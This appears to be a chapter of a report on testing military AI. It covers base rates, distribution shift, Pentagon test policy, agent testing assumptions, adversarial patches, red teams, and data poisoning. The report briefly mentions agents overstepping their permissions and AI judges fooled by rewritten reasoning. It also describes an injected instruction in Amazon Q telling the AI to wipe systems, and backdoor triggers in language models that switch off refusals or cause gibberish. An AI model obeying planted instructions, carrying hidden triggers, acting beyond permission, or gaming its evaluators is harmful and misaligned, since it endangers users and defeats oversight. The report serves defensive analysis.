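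Against such an opponent, testers have to search for weak points as well as sample typical situations. The result of a search might be that a skilled team with the gun's technical documents spent six weeks looking and found no attack that worked. That result is useful, but testers cannot calculate a failure rate from it.

### Few targets, many alarms

Even a trustworthy error rate can mislead people about what an alarm means. Suppose that a recogniser flags 99% of hostile vehicles (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over 99% of harmless ones (its specificity). It scans 100,000 vehicles, of which 1 in 1,000 is hostile:

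| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are real, or about 9%. If the testers had used equal numbers of hostile and harmless vehicles, as they might to save time, 99% of the same recogniser's alarms would have been real. An officer who had read only the report of that test would greatly overestimate the chance that the symbol on her map marks a hostile vehicle.

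The Pentagon's manual lists accuracy, precision and recall among its measures for AI models. Recall is another name for sensitivity. Precision is the share of alarms that are real. It depends on how common targets are, so a figure from the test range does not apply in a valley with fewer of them. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, is the least helpful for rare targets, because software that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate on these vehicles.

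Raising the specificity to 99.9% would make about half of the alarms real. Adding a second sensor with the same error rates would help more. If it confirms an alarm, the chance that the target is real rises from 9% to about 91%. This figure assumes that the two sensors' errors are independent, but two cameras looking through the same fog will often make the same mistake.

### Civilian pictures, military targets

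Distribution shift is a particular problem for armed forces because military footage is scarce, which tempts engineers to start with models trained on civilian images. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) measures how well such models work on military scenes.

In one test, eight families of widely used detectors were run on 3,316 frames filmed in France and Norway for a European defence project. The frames show people, cars, tanks and other armoured vehicles, some of them in snow or partly behind trees. The footage is private, so none of the models can have been trained on it. The task was fairly easy in one respect, because the detectors had to mark people and vehicles but not tell a tank from a bus. Even so, the best detector only approached an average precision of 30%. This measure combines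 how many of the real objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct, and a perfect detector scores 100%.

The researchers then gave the models extra training on civilian drone footage of Chinese cities. The models got better at aerial views and worse at ground-level views. A team that had tested only on aerial views would have reported an improvement.

The 30% reflects more than distribution shift, because small and half-hidden objects are hard for any detector, and the study did not include a detector trained on military footage for comparison. All the aerial film came from France and all the ground film from Norway, so differences between the two views might partly reflect location. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military data is "still crucial". The results show that civilian training is not enough, but they do not show how much military data would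 help.

Switching from one kind of infrared image to another can be even more damaging. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025), one detector scored between 0.29 and 0.61 on three common collections, where 1 means marking exactly the right pixels. On a fourth collection, of tiny ships seen from space, it scored 0.001. Testing on only the first three would have shown that results vary, but not that the detector could fail almost completely.

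*Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) found a similar decline among detectors that accept any category a user types in. The best detector scored 0.53 out of 1 on one collection of aerial images, and scores fell as testing moved to collections with smaller objects and finer categories. The paper plots cumulative scores, which include the better early results, so performance on the last images was worse than the curve suggests.

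In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) list location, sensor and season among the usual causes of distribution shift in drone pictures. They compared three open-source tools for detecting it and found trade-offs between how well the tools detect a shift and how quickly they respond. A drone's small computer may be too slow for the most sensitive method. Before fielding, testers can at least report a separate score for each season, place and sensor, so that a commander preparing to fight in snow does not have to rely on an average of mostly summer results.

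### The Pentagon's manual and its software pathway

Manual 5000.101, which took effect on 9 December 2024, applies many of these ideas, and the Pentagon does not seem to have replaced it. Testers must measure how much the test data differ from the training data, and how closely the test data match the place where troops will use the system. They must gather evidence across the whole range of intended conditions and test the model as part of the complete system, with its operators. Programme managers must give testers access to the training data and the model's technical specifications, and must define in advance what will trigger new tests after fielding. The manual does not set a required number of trials or a confidence level. This is reasonable, since a jammer and a missile need different ones, but it leaves the most contentious decision to each programme.

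The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples people have labelled. It does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, or to generative AI, the kind that writes text and now drives most AI agents. The Department of Defense intends to extend the manual to these when test procedures for them "mature". Test plans must already allow for hallucinations, even though these are mainly a fault of generative AI.

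A program office also needs to find the right rules. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main route for buying software in quick, repeated releases. They traced a hypothetical program through the planning phase and checked whether official documents explained what the office should do about five concerns. The program combines images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. For comparison, they did the same with a conventional program that plans fuel-efficient flights.

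Lugo and Davis rated the guidance on testing "Explicit", their top grade. They rated the guidance on the other four concerns (data, cybersecurity and traceability, upkeep after release, and human oversight) "Partial". The core documents don't specify, for example, how far performance may fall before the office has to retrain the model. The existing guidance was generally sufficient for the flight planner, so the gaps come from the AI rather than the pathway as a whole.

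The top grade for testing is weaker than it looks because the core documents on the pathway contain little about AI, and the useful detail is in supplementary guidance from the Pentagon's AI office. A team that doesn't know about this guidance may test a learning system as if it were ordinary software. One analyst assigned all the grades, and the list of documents does not include Manual 5000.101. Adding the manual would strengthen the case for "Explicit" where a program uses supervised learning. It would probably not change the grade for upkeep, because the manual requires timely detection of changes in the data but sets no threshold. The study also graded documents rather than practice, and officials do not always follow the documents they have, as the Government Accountability Office's survey of ten AI projects has shown.

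### Agent Network and the eight assumptions

The Pentagon's AI test manual probably does not cover Agent Network, the department's system of agents for battle management and targeting. *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the Department of War's announcement of 25 June 2026, says the project builds on earlier work by Palantir and Lumbra and refers to the strengths of "frontier AI companies", which mostly sell generative AI. If the agents run on generative AI, the manual does not cover them, although the Pentagon's general rules on testing still may.

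The agents are meant to give commanders options "within seconds". The Department of War promises that the system will undergo "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight", but its announcement gives no criteria for passing. The project is also under pressure to deploy quickly. In a speech covered in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the barriers that the Pentagon was "blowing up", and ordered at least monthly reports on how fast projects of this kind deploy AI.

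Richard and colleagues use Agent Network to introduce a broader question, which is whether established test methods work for agents at all. They collected 26 public documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and extracted from them the 240 testing practices mentioned earlier. For each method they asked what it presupposes about the system under test. They kept an assumption only if a description of a method stated it or directly implied it. Eight remained, in four clusters:

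| Cluster | What testers assume | How an agentic system can break the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Behaviour falls into classes, and one example can stand for its class | Two troop transfers look alike, but one leaves the main attack unprotected |
| | Testers know the inputs in advance | The agent decides which sources to consult |
| | The connected tools and systems are fixed | An ally's system joins after certification |
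| Stability | Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Two staffs enter the same problem and get different plans |
| | Evidence stays valid until somebody declares a change | The agent passes its own inferences to the next watch as if they were observations |
| | The objective stays fixed | The agent reorders priorities, and nobody can tell whether it adapted or misread the commander |
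| Composability | Tests of the parts predict the whole | Plans for supply, strikes and reconnaissance are each sound but assume different timetables |
| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has time to stop it | Recommendations arrive faster than an officer can check them |

The zero-failure rule assumes that repeated trials are independent. With the gun, testers could restore that independence by spreading trials over more days. With an agent that remembers earlier trials, each trial can influence the next. Testers can wipe its memory between trials, but then they are testing the agent without the memory it will have in service.

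Models that test well separately can be unsafe in combination. The group cites an experiment in which an attacker combined two models that each complied with fewer than 3% of harmful requests, and obtained unsafe output 43% of the time. The attacker chose the combination in order to cause harm, so the result does not predict how often a military system would go wrong without an attacker.

The narrower claims that Richard and colleagues still consider possible are of four kinds:

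- The agent is fit for one role in stated conditions, such as proposing supply routes in one region from a fixed list of databases. Makers of self-driving cars limit their claims in a similar way, but they can list road types and speeds more easily than an army can list what an enemy might do.
- Testers can recognise a bad sequence of steps even when the final answer looks acceptable. An agent might recommend the right bridge after consulting a map that it had no permission to open.
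- Software checks the most serious actions against written rules before the agent can carry them out.
- The agent's results vary from run to run by no more than a stated amount. Testers measure this by repeating a task with the same model, tools and starting memory.

People take a long time to read every step of every run, so developers use other AI models as judges. In one experiment the group cites, researchers rewrote an agent's stated reasoning but left its actions unchanged, and the judges' false positive rate rose by up to 90%. An agent could therefore get a better mark for the same conduct by explaining itself well. For this reason, the group considers such judges suitable for sorting through results but not for certification.

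Where uncertainty remains, Richard and colleagues propose that approval should expire under stated conditions and that a named authority should be responsible for the risk. They did not assess how to recover the assumption about supervision, because that requires experiments on people. This is a large omission for Agent Network because the Pentagon's main assurance to the public is that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

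### Does the conclusion follow from a literature review?

Reading 26 documents is a reasonable way to establish what published methods assume in the United States, Britain and NATO. It cannot show what testers do in classified programs, or what experienced test-range staff do without writing it down, and the researchers acknowledge both limits. The dozen interviews help only a little, because the researchers chose the experts through personal contacts.

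The claim that agents weaken all eight assumptions goes beyond the review. The group inferred it mainly from how agents work, with support from experiments outside command and control, and did no testing of its own. The inference is plausible for each assumption, but the group did not estimate the size of the effect. The gun's trials were not fully independent either, and a team could make up for a weak correlation between trials by running more of them. Nobody has published a figure for that correlation in a military agent. If it is weak, existing methods need more runs and some care, but if it is strong, testers might learn very little even from thousands of runs.

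Developers can also make a system less agentic. They could limit the agent to a fixed list of databases, clear its memory after every watch and forbid it to create helpers. Agent Network would then satisfy several of the assumptions again, but it would be somewhat less useful. The Pentagon has not published enough about Agent Network's design to show whether it works this way.

The review therefore supports the group's cautious conclusion about published methods. The burden of proof is on the people who want to field Agent Network, and their promise of rigorous testing is not evidence until they explain which tests they mean. As a fairly cheap first experiment, they could give the agents the same planning problem several hundred times, half with the memory of a month's work and half with an empty memory, and publish how much the recommended targets differ between the two groups.

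## Testing against an opponent who tries to deceive the system

An opponent who found the anti-drone gun's blind path could make a rare failure routine. A recogniser's average accuracy can be similarly misleading, because the people in front of the camera partly control what it records.

Suppose testers have 1,000 pictures of tanks, and each crew can hang its camouflage net in ten ways. In 300 of the pictures, exactly one arrangement defeats the recogniser, and in the other 700 none does. If the crews hang their nets at random, the recogniser misses 3% of the tanks on average, because 300 of the 10,000 combinations of picture and arrangement defeat it. If every crew knows which arrangement works, the recogniser misses 30%.

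### The largest loss over a permitted set

Researchers write the average case and the worst case like this:

average loss = E[ L(f(x), y) ]

worst-case loss = E[ max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is an input, such as a picture, and y is the correct answer. The model is f, so f(x) is its answer. The loss L is a number that grows as the answer gets worse; in the simplest version it is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The symbol δ (delta) stands for a change to the input, and S is the set of changes that the opponent may make. For each picture, "max" takes the largest loss that any change in S can cause, and E averages these losses over all the pictures. In the camouflage example, S contains ten arrangements of the nets and the worst-case loss is 0.3.

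*Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such attacks, uses a close variant that measures how far the answer moves from the model's original answer, not the correct one. It defines S by a limit on the size of δ. In its example, a model recognised a robin with 98% confidence, then misclassified it after each pixel changed by less than 4/255 of its range, too little for a person to notice. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example.

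An enemy army usually can't edit the images inside a drone, but it can change the scene the drone films. A tester might therefore define S, the set of changes the opponent may make, as any printed sheet up to 2 m wide that lies flat on a vehicle's roof. This choice largely determines the result. If S is too small, the test leaves out tricks that an opponent will use, but if S is broad enough to include burying the vehicle, no camera-based system can pass.

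The formula also assumes that the opponent can find the worst change. Guo and colleagues classify attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker has the model's design and parameters, perhaps from a captured drone. A grey-box attacker has some of this information, such as the design without the parameters. A black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs, but can develop an attack on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the real one. A test result means little unless the testers say which kind of attacker they assumed.

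### From dummy tanks to misleading text

Armies used dummy tanks long before computers examined pictures, and testers still have to cover the old tricks along with the new ones:

| Deception | What the opponent does | What testers need to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy | Shows the sensor a cheap copy of a target | The copy's shape, heat and radar echo, and the number of copies |
| Camouflage | Hides a real target or breaks up its outline | Netting, background, season and viewing angle |
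| Spoofed signal | Sends a counterfeit navigation or identification signal | The signal's strength and timing, and whether the genuine signal still gets through |
| Printed pattern | Adds a pattern designed to defeat a model | Size, position, distance, angle, light, and how much the designer knew |
| Misleading text | Plants false reports or hidden instructions in documents that a language model reads | The source, the wording, and the tools that the model can operate |

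A human check is a better safeguard against printed patterns than against decoys, provided that somebody looks at the picture before the weapon fires. A good decoy deceives people as well as software, so an officer who checks the picture may make the same mistake. A printed pattern can defeat the software while the officer still sees a tank with an odd sticker on it. In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), Matt Turek of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, gave the example of a sticker that makes software classify a tank as a school bus.

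A language model receives both its orders and its reading material as text, so it can mistake a sentence in a captured report for an order. Testers have to check whether the model's summary of the report is wrong, and whether the model did anything that nobody on its own side requested, such as opening a file or sending a message.

### Two studies of printed patterns

Many published attacks on aerial recognisers exist only on a computer, where a researcher pastes a pattern into stored pictures and counts the errors. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, designed their patterns within three physical limits: the colours their printer could produce, the flat space on a vehicle, and the fine detail that a camera loses with altitude. They printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours and found the printed colours about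 46% less vivid than those requested.

They tested the patterns on 11 models, using 2,534 views of three vehicles in a simulated city. Four of the models were detectors, which draw a box around each vehicle, and the others were segmentation models, which label every pixel. The researchers also tested an ordinary design of the same size, because anything on a roof hides part of the vehicle.

On the four detectors, the printable pattern succeeded 3–5% of the time and the ordinary design 1–5%. The gap between them was at most two percentage points on any one detector, but ranged from under 2 points to about 60 on the segmentation models. Against one segmentation model, which the researchers had used to design the pattern, success from nearly overhead fell from 69% at an altitude of 19–30 m to 4% at 50–63 m.

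The researchers then printed the pattern and put it on two die-cast model vehicles. They imitated altitude by choosing the camera's distance, since a small vehicle close to a camera fills as much of the picture as a large one far away. They photographed the vehicles with and without the pattern from the same positions. In 21 pairs of photographs that matched the simulated altitudes, the pattern never hid the vehicle.

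By the zero-failure rule, 21 trials without a success exclude success rates above 13.3%. The simulated success rate from nearly overhead was 12.1%, which is below that limit, so the photographs can't show whether printing weakened the pattern. A pattern with that success rate would still fail 21 times in a row about 7% of the time. The 13.3% limit also assumes independent trials, but the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions. If all pairs from the same position always gave the same result, the limit would be about 35%.

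The pattern hid a vehicle once, at very close range, but the researchers excluded that pair because it corresponded to an altitude below those simulated. They warn against applying the 13.3% limit to full-size vehicles outdoors.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, report results for real cars, filmed from about 40 m up in a side street and from a drone at 60 m over a car park. The attacker had full knowledge of the detector, an older model called YOLOv3. One pattern was a sheet on the car's roof, about 1.2 m by 0.8 m, and another was a set of strips on the ground around the car. The figures below show how far each pattern reduced the detector's confidence that a vehicle was there:

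| Pattern | On the computer | In the side street |
|---|---|---|
| Sheet on the roof | Up to 73% | 66–80% |
| Strips around the car | Up to 86% | 25–57% |

The roof sheet kept nearly all of its effect in the side street, but its effect in the car park varied from 25% to 79%. The strips lost much of their effect. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips depend on exact placement, whereas a sheet on the roof moves with the car. Shrestha and colleagues cite this study as evidence of a large gap between digital and physical results, which is true of the strips but not of the roof sheet in the side street.

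The comparison is rough because Woo and Lee used slightly different measures in the computer tests and the outdoor trials. A detector with lower confidence may still report a car, depending on its alarm threshold. In the computer tests, even a random pattern on the roof cut the detector's average precision from 56% to 20%, and the designed pattern cut it to about 6%. Woo and Lee report no outdoor trial with a randomly patterned sheet, so some of the outdoor effect may come from simply covering the roof. They also credit a 2022 paper by Du and colleagues in their table of outdoor results, so the measurements may not be new.

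### Neither easy nor negligible

Shrestha and colleagues designed a separate pattern for each of 24 views, and every pattern succeeded on its own view. This method can produce the striking pictures that people often have in mind when they call these attacks easy, in which a small pattern makes a whole vehicle vanish. A single printable pattern for all vehicles succeeded on 42% of the same views. That figure is more relevant because an army has to paint its trucks before it knows where the enemy's drone will be. Even the 42% comes from a simulation in which the attacker had access to the model.

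It would be just as wrong to conclude from 21 photographs of toy cars that the threat is negligible. The outdoor results suggest that it is not, at least for one old detector at low altitude. A printed sheet is also cheap, and an army that captures a drone could test many designs against it before choosing one.

The military effect depends on how many looks the drone gets. If the drone's misses are spread evenly over the pictures, a pattern that works in 12% of them offers little protection against a drone that circles for ten minutes. But if the pattern works whenever the drone comes from the east, it could hide the vehicle for a whole pass. Testers therefore need to count missed vehicles per pass as well as per picture.

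### What a red team does and reports

A red team is a group authorized to imitate an adversary's attacks. According to the NIST definition cited in DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), it aims to improve security by demonstrating the effects of successful attacks and what works for the defenders.

When Pentagon testers check ordinary cybersecurity, they study the requirements, map the places where an attacker could get in, look for weaknesses with the engineers' help, and then attack as an enemy would. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, told potential contractors that the Pentagon had no equivalent sequence for AI. He also told SIGNAL Media, in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, that testers had focused too much on the model. An opponent can also interfere with the system's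 surroundings, sensors, data links or training data.

A red team needs trials with and without the deception under otherwise identical conditions. This is difficult with printed patterns. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, point out that reprinting a pattern, moving it or changing a person's pose can all affect the result. They displayed patterns on a screen attached to life-sized cardboard figures, which made trials repeatable but less like conditions on a street.

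The team should report how often each attack worked, how often a harmless object of the same size had the same effect, and what the attackers knew. It should also report the attacks that failed, so that a commander can tell whether the team found one weakness in two attempts or in two hundred.

### From GARD to SABER

DARPA launched a programme called GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception) in 2019. DARPA (2019) explained that existing defences protected only against specific attacks their designers had defined in advance, and that GARD was to produce defences against broad categories of attack. The programme was due to wind down in fiscal year 2024, and by March of that year DARPA had passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's AI office.

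DARPA's *GARD* lists resources the programme left for public use, including a testbed called Armory, a software toolbox for attacking and defending models, and a set of images for studying printed patterns in real scenes. Researchers can use Armory to test a defence against known attacks in different scenarios, according to DARPA (2021). These tools and images are useful for comparing defences, but they do not guarantee that a model will resist an attack nobody has tried.

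Bastian runs SABER, a DARPA programme that tests whole military systems. DARPA's *SABER* acknowledges that nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings and that the risks to fielded systems are largely unknown. DARPA plans for a red team to combine physical tricks, attacks on models, hacking and electronic warfare, such as jamming. The programme excludes ordinary hacking that only shuts a vehicle down, because its focus is effects on the AI.

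The schedule covers 24 months. After four months of planning, the red team spends nine months attacking a ground vehicle that drives itself over rough terrain, then nine months attacking a drone that can finish its mission after losing contact with its operator. According to the slides Bastian showed contractors, each exercise includes four experiments, at the end of its first, third, sixth and ninth months.

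Bastian proposed to score the red team's effectiveness, R, with this formula:

R = 1 / (θₚP + θₜT + θ꜀C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, on a common scale. The three θ (theta) weights add up to 1. A red team scores higher if it does more damage, works faster or spends less. By the third experiment in each exercise, the score should be 20% above its starting value.

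If a vehicle normally averages 20 km/h but manages only 12 km/h under attack, P is 0.6. With T at 0.5, C at 0.4 and equal weights, R is 2. If the red team halves its time, T falls to 0.25 and R rises to 2.4, which meets the 20% target even though the attack slows the vehicle no further. A commander would therefore want to see the three figures separately. The formula also needs adjusting for the drone, because the slides define its P as the mission's failure rate divided by its success rate, so a more damaging attack would raise P and lower the red team's score.

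DARPA does not appear to have published any SABER results. In February 2026, Military & Aerospace Electronics reported in *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* that BAE Systems had received a $3.9 million contract. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. SABER covers models that classify what sensors detect, so testing a system like Agent Network against misleading text would need a separate programme.

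### Defences and their costs

In adversarial training, engineers search for inputs that defeat the model, add them to the training data with the correct labels, and retrain it. This takes much more computing than ordinary training. It also tends to make the model less accurate on unaltered pictures, because it can no longer rely on fine details that are useful but easy for an opponent to alter.

Whether hardening a model is worthwhile depends on how many targets carry a pattern. Suppose an ordinary model finds 95% of plain tanks but only 20% of patterned ones, while a hardened model finds 90% and 60%. The hardened model finds more tanks once more than one in nine has a pattern. But a survey of today's tanks could mislead a buyer, since an army that learns of the weakness will put patterns on all its tanks.

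Using several types of sensor makes deception more work, because ink that confuses a camera does little to a radar echo. The drawback depends on how engineers combine the sensors. If a camera finds 95% of tanks and a radar finds 90%, and their errors are independent, requiring both to detect a tank lowers the share found to about 86%. Accepting an alarm from either sensor raises it to 99.5%, but the crew then gets the false alarms from both. An opponent can also attack both sensors at once, for example by adding a heater and metal reflectors to a decoy. Bagley and colleagues note that researchers have already extended physical attacks to infrared cameras and radar target recognition.

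A consistency check compares each new reading with other information the system has. Woo and Lee suggest looking for a vehicle that vanishes and reappears across video frames. Similarly, a navigation computer can reject a satellite position that would require the drone to have jumped 3 km in a second. But real events can also look inconsistent. A tank that drives behind trees vanishes from the video too, so a strict check produces extra warnings or makes the system discard correct readings. A looser check may miss an error that an opponent introduces slowly.

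A certified bound is a proof that no change in a stated set can alter the model's answer. In one approach, the model classifies many small windows of a picture separately and takes the most common answer. Suppose it classifies 70 of 100 windows as "tank" and 30 as "truck", and a pattern of the permitted size can touch at most 12 windows. Even if the pattern changes all 12 from "tank" to "truck", "tank" still wins by 58 to 42. This method is less accurate on unaltered pictures, because each window shows only part of the vehicle and the model can't use the whole shape. The proof doesn't cover an opponent who uses a larger pattern or builds a decoy, and it guarantees only that the answer won't change, even if that answer is wrong.

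### When an attack fails

Evidence that an uncertified defence works comes from the attacks testers have tried. Bagley and colleagues report that two early methods, adversarial training and distillation, were somewhat effective, but that later attackers easily got round them. An opponent who knows about a defence can design the next attack to get past it. Testers need to do the same, because replaying old attack patterns shows only that the defence stops those patterns.

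An attack may also fail because it was poorly designed, even if the model is not immune. Shrestha and colleagues' first attack on a segmentation model called UPerNet-Swin-T had a success rate of 0.5%, hardly better than the 0.3% for an ordinary design. They then noticed that the software designing the pattern had been getting worse at its task as it ran. After they corrected the method, the success rate rose to 5.9%, with no change to the model.

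Red teams can catch some of these mistakes by removing the limits on an attack. An attack that can change every pixel in an image by any amount should defeat almost any model, so if it fails, the attack itself is probably faulty.

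## Keeping the fielded system the same as the tested one

Suppose a red team spends six weeks attacking the anti-drone gun, and an engineer then lowers the gun's confidence threshold for treating an object as a drone from 90% to 70%. The gun will fire more often, and the red team's report will no longer describe it accurately. Test results hold only for the weights (a model's learned parameters), code and settings that the testers used. The training data matter too, because they are the best clue to anything that somebody may have hidden in the weights. Keeping all of this unchanged between the test range and the field is information assurance in its original sense, and integrity is the property that matters most.

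### Hashes, signatures and records

To check that a file has not changed, engineers use a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file's contents. With a good modern hash function, changing one weight out of a billion produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. When testers finish with the gun, they can record the hashes of its model, code and settings. The gun's computer can recalculate them each time it starts and keep the gun from arming if any differ.

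An intruder who can replace the model might also replace the list of hashes. The developer therefore signs the list with a secret key, and the gun checks the signature with a matching public key, which can't be used to forge signatures. The secret key has to stay somewhere safer than the gun, because an enemy might capture the gun.

These checks protect a file only after somebody has signed it. Other controls have to cover the earlier stages of a model's life, and every control has a gap:

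| Stage | What somebody could alter | Main control | What the control misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | An opponent plants pictures or web pages where engineers will gather them | Provenance records, which state where each item came from and when | A genuine picture of a scene that the opponent staged |
| Labelling | A contractor labels some tanks as trucks | A second person relabels a sample | A few false labels outside the sample |
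| Training | An insider changes the training code or the weights | Access control, logs and a network with no outside connection | An insider who has permission |
| Purchase | A supplier delivers a model or code library with a hidden fault | An inventory of every component, and access to the training records | A fault that nobody has discovered yet |
| Update | An intruder swaps the file on its way to the gun | Signatures and hashes | A fault that was there before the developer signed |
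| Field use | A technician changes a setting | Access control, and a hash check at start-up | Changes in the weather or the enemy's tactics |

Isolated networks keep out remote intruders, but updates still have to get in, often on a disk carried in by hand. When researchers find a flaw in a library, a software inventory helps the Pentagon identify which weapons contain it, but the inventory does not stop an attack.

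The gap in the update row has already caused trouble. In July 2025 an attacker exploited a flaw in the process that builds Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant, and inserted a malicious instruction into the official release. According to War on the Rocks, the instruction directed the AI to wipe users' systems and delete their cloud resources. The altered release was public for two days and had more than 964,000 installations. Only a syntax error by the attacker prevented damage. Customers could not have detected the change by comparing their download with the official release, because the two were identical.

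### Poisoned data and hidden triggers

Crude data poisoning, such as labelling half the tanks as trucks, lowers a model's accuracy enough for testers to notice. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model misbehaves only when its input contains a trigger that the attacker chose. Attackers plant backdoors deliberately, whereas the printed patterns that red teams use exploit weaknesses left by accident in training.

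Suppose a labelling contractor secretly adds 300 pictures to the training data, each showing a tank with an orange triangle on its turret and labelled "truck". The model learns to label tanks with the triangle as trucks, but otherwise learns to recognise tanks as usual. If none of the testers' 10,000 pictures contains an orange triangle, the model can score as well as one trained without the contractor's pictures. Testing it on another million ordinary pictures would not reveal the flaw. The enemy could then paint triangles on all of its tanks, just as it could send every drone along the gun's blind path.

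An opponent may not need an accomplice to corrupt the gun's model. If engineers retrain the model on recordings from the base, the opponent can fly unarmed drones with a red stripe just outside the gun's range for months. Engineers who label these flights as harmless may teach the model to ignore drones with red stripes. The provenance records would still be correct, because the recordings are genuine.

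Researchers used to assume that to poison a model, an attacker had to control a fixed share of its training data, such as 0.1%. That would protect large language models, because 0.1% of their data is an enormous amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They wanted the models to write gibberish after a trigger and behave normally otherwise, so they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained the trigger followed by several hundred random word fragments, and most began with a passage of ordinary text.

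The attack worked with 250 poisoned documents at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data. It did not work with 100. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is roughly how unpredictable text is. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably damaged, and in the poisoned models perplexity rose by more than 200.

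In a second experiment, the team trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. The trigger worked almost every time, but similar-looking ones did not, so a tester who happened to try one of those would have seen nothing unusual. The team also further trained a version of Llama, a widely used model, to refuse harmful requests except after the trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data.

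Adding clean data therefore does little to reduce the effect of poisoned documents, and it makes them harder to find. Suppose 250 documents in a collection of 100 million are poisoned. An auditor who reads 10,000 at random has about a 2.5% chance of seeing at least one, and would have to read about 1.2 million for a 95% chance.

The implications for weapons are less clear. The largest model in the study was small by 2026 standards, and producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach. The researchers put the documents into the training data themselves, so the study does not show how hard it would be to get them past a careful data collector. They also did not test image recognisers. If a tank recogniser learns only from a private military collection, outsiders have few chances to add to the data, so the main worry is insiders and labelling contractors. Military agents that run on commercial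 language models are probably more exposed, because much of those models' training text comes from the public web.

### How far detection works

Finding a trigger phrase by guessing is impractical. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases, and testing them all at a million per second would take nearly four years.

Testers who have an image model's weights can search for hidden triggers more effectively. They can calculate the smallest pattern that, when added to any image, makes the model label it a truck, then repeat this for tanks, buses and the other classes. If "truck" needs only a tiny patch and the others need large ones, the model may contain a trigger. This method works best when the trigger is a small, fixed patch. It may miss a trigger that is spread faintly across the whole image or is an ordinary object. It can also raise false alarms, because clean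 models have natural weaknesses too.

Further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that it slowly reduced the success of the language-switching attack, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They had too few cases to explain why the speed differed. A tester who does not know the trigger has no direct way to tell whether the further training has worked.

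A scan that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence, and most of the protection has to come from controlling who supplies and labels the data. In manual 5000.101, the Department of Defense requires testers to include data poisoning when they examine whether a system would survive an attack. To test those controls, the testers could poison a copy of the training data and see whether anyone on the programme notices.

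### Permission to run on a network

Before a system can run on a Pentagon network, an authorising official must accept the cybersecurity risk and issue an authorisation to operate. The programme first works out how much harm a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do. It then selects and implements security controls to match, and an assessor checks them. Any remaining faults go into a plan for fixing them. The official can then approve the system, approve it with conditions or refuse.

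The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) adapts this process to AI by separating the model from the infrastructure that runs it. The infrastructure needs an authorisation to operate. The model needs only a lighter review, called "Assess Only", which produces evidence such as scan results, a component inventory, the model's source and training history, and its test results. This evidence goes into the infrastructure's file for the authorising official.

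Adding a model to an approved system will therefore "typically not require a new system authorization", unless the system's risk changes. That is reasonable for security, since replacing one image model with another seldom opens a new way into the network. It is less reassuring about behaviour, because a new model could mistake twice as many helicopters for drones as the old one did without adding any cybersecurity risk. Authorising officials should take a model's performance into account, but they are not responsible for it.

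Much of the guide is also optional, because organisations choose which of its controls are appropriate and feasible. It does not apply retroactively to systems already in operation, although organisations should use it in their annual reviews.

Two months after the guide came out, the Pentagon replaced the process behind it, the Risk Management Framework. *Pentagon launches new cyber risk management approach focused on speed, continuous monitoring* (Friedman, 2025) dates the announcement to 24 September 2025. The Department of War criticised the old framework for its "static checklists and manual processes" and introduced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct with five phases: design, build, test, onboard and operations. Automated tools are to monitor a system continuously once it joins the network, instead of relying on occasional snapshots as the old process did. Pentagon rules from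 September 2026 still refer to the guide and to the Assess Only review.

Continuous monitoring suits software that changes every week. It should quickly catch an intruder who alters a file on the gun's computer, but it would probably not catch a backdoor in a model that the programme installed, because every file would match the approved version.

### Code that an AI has written

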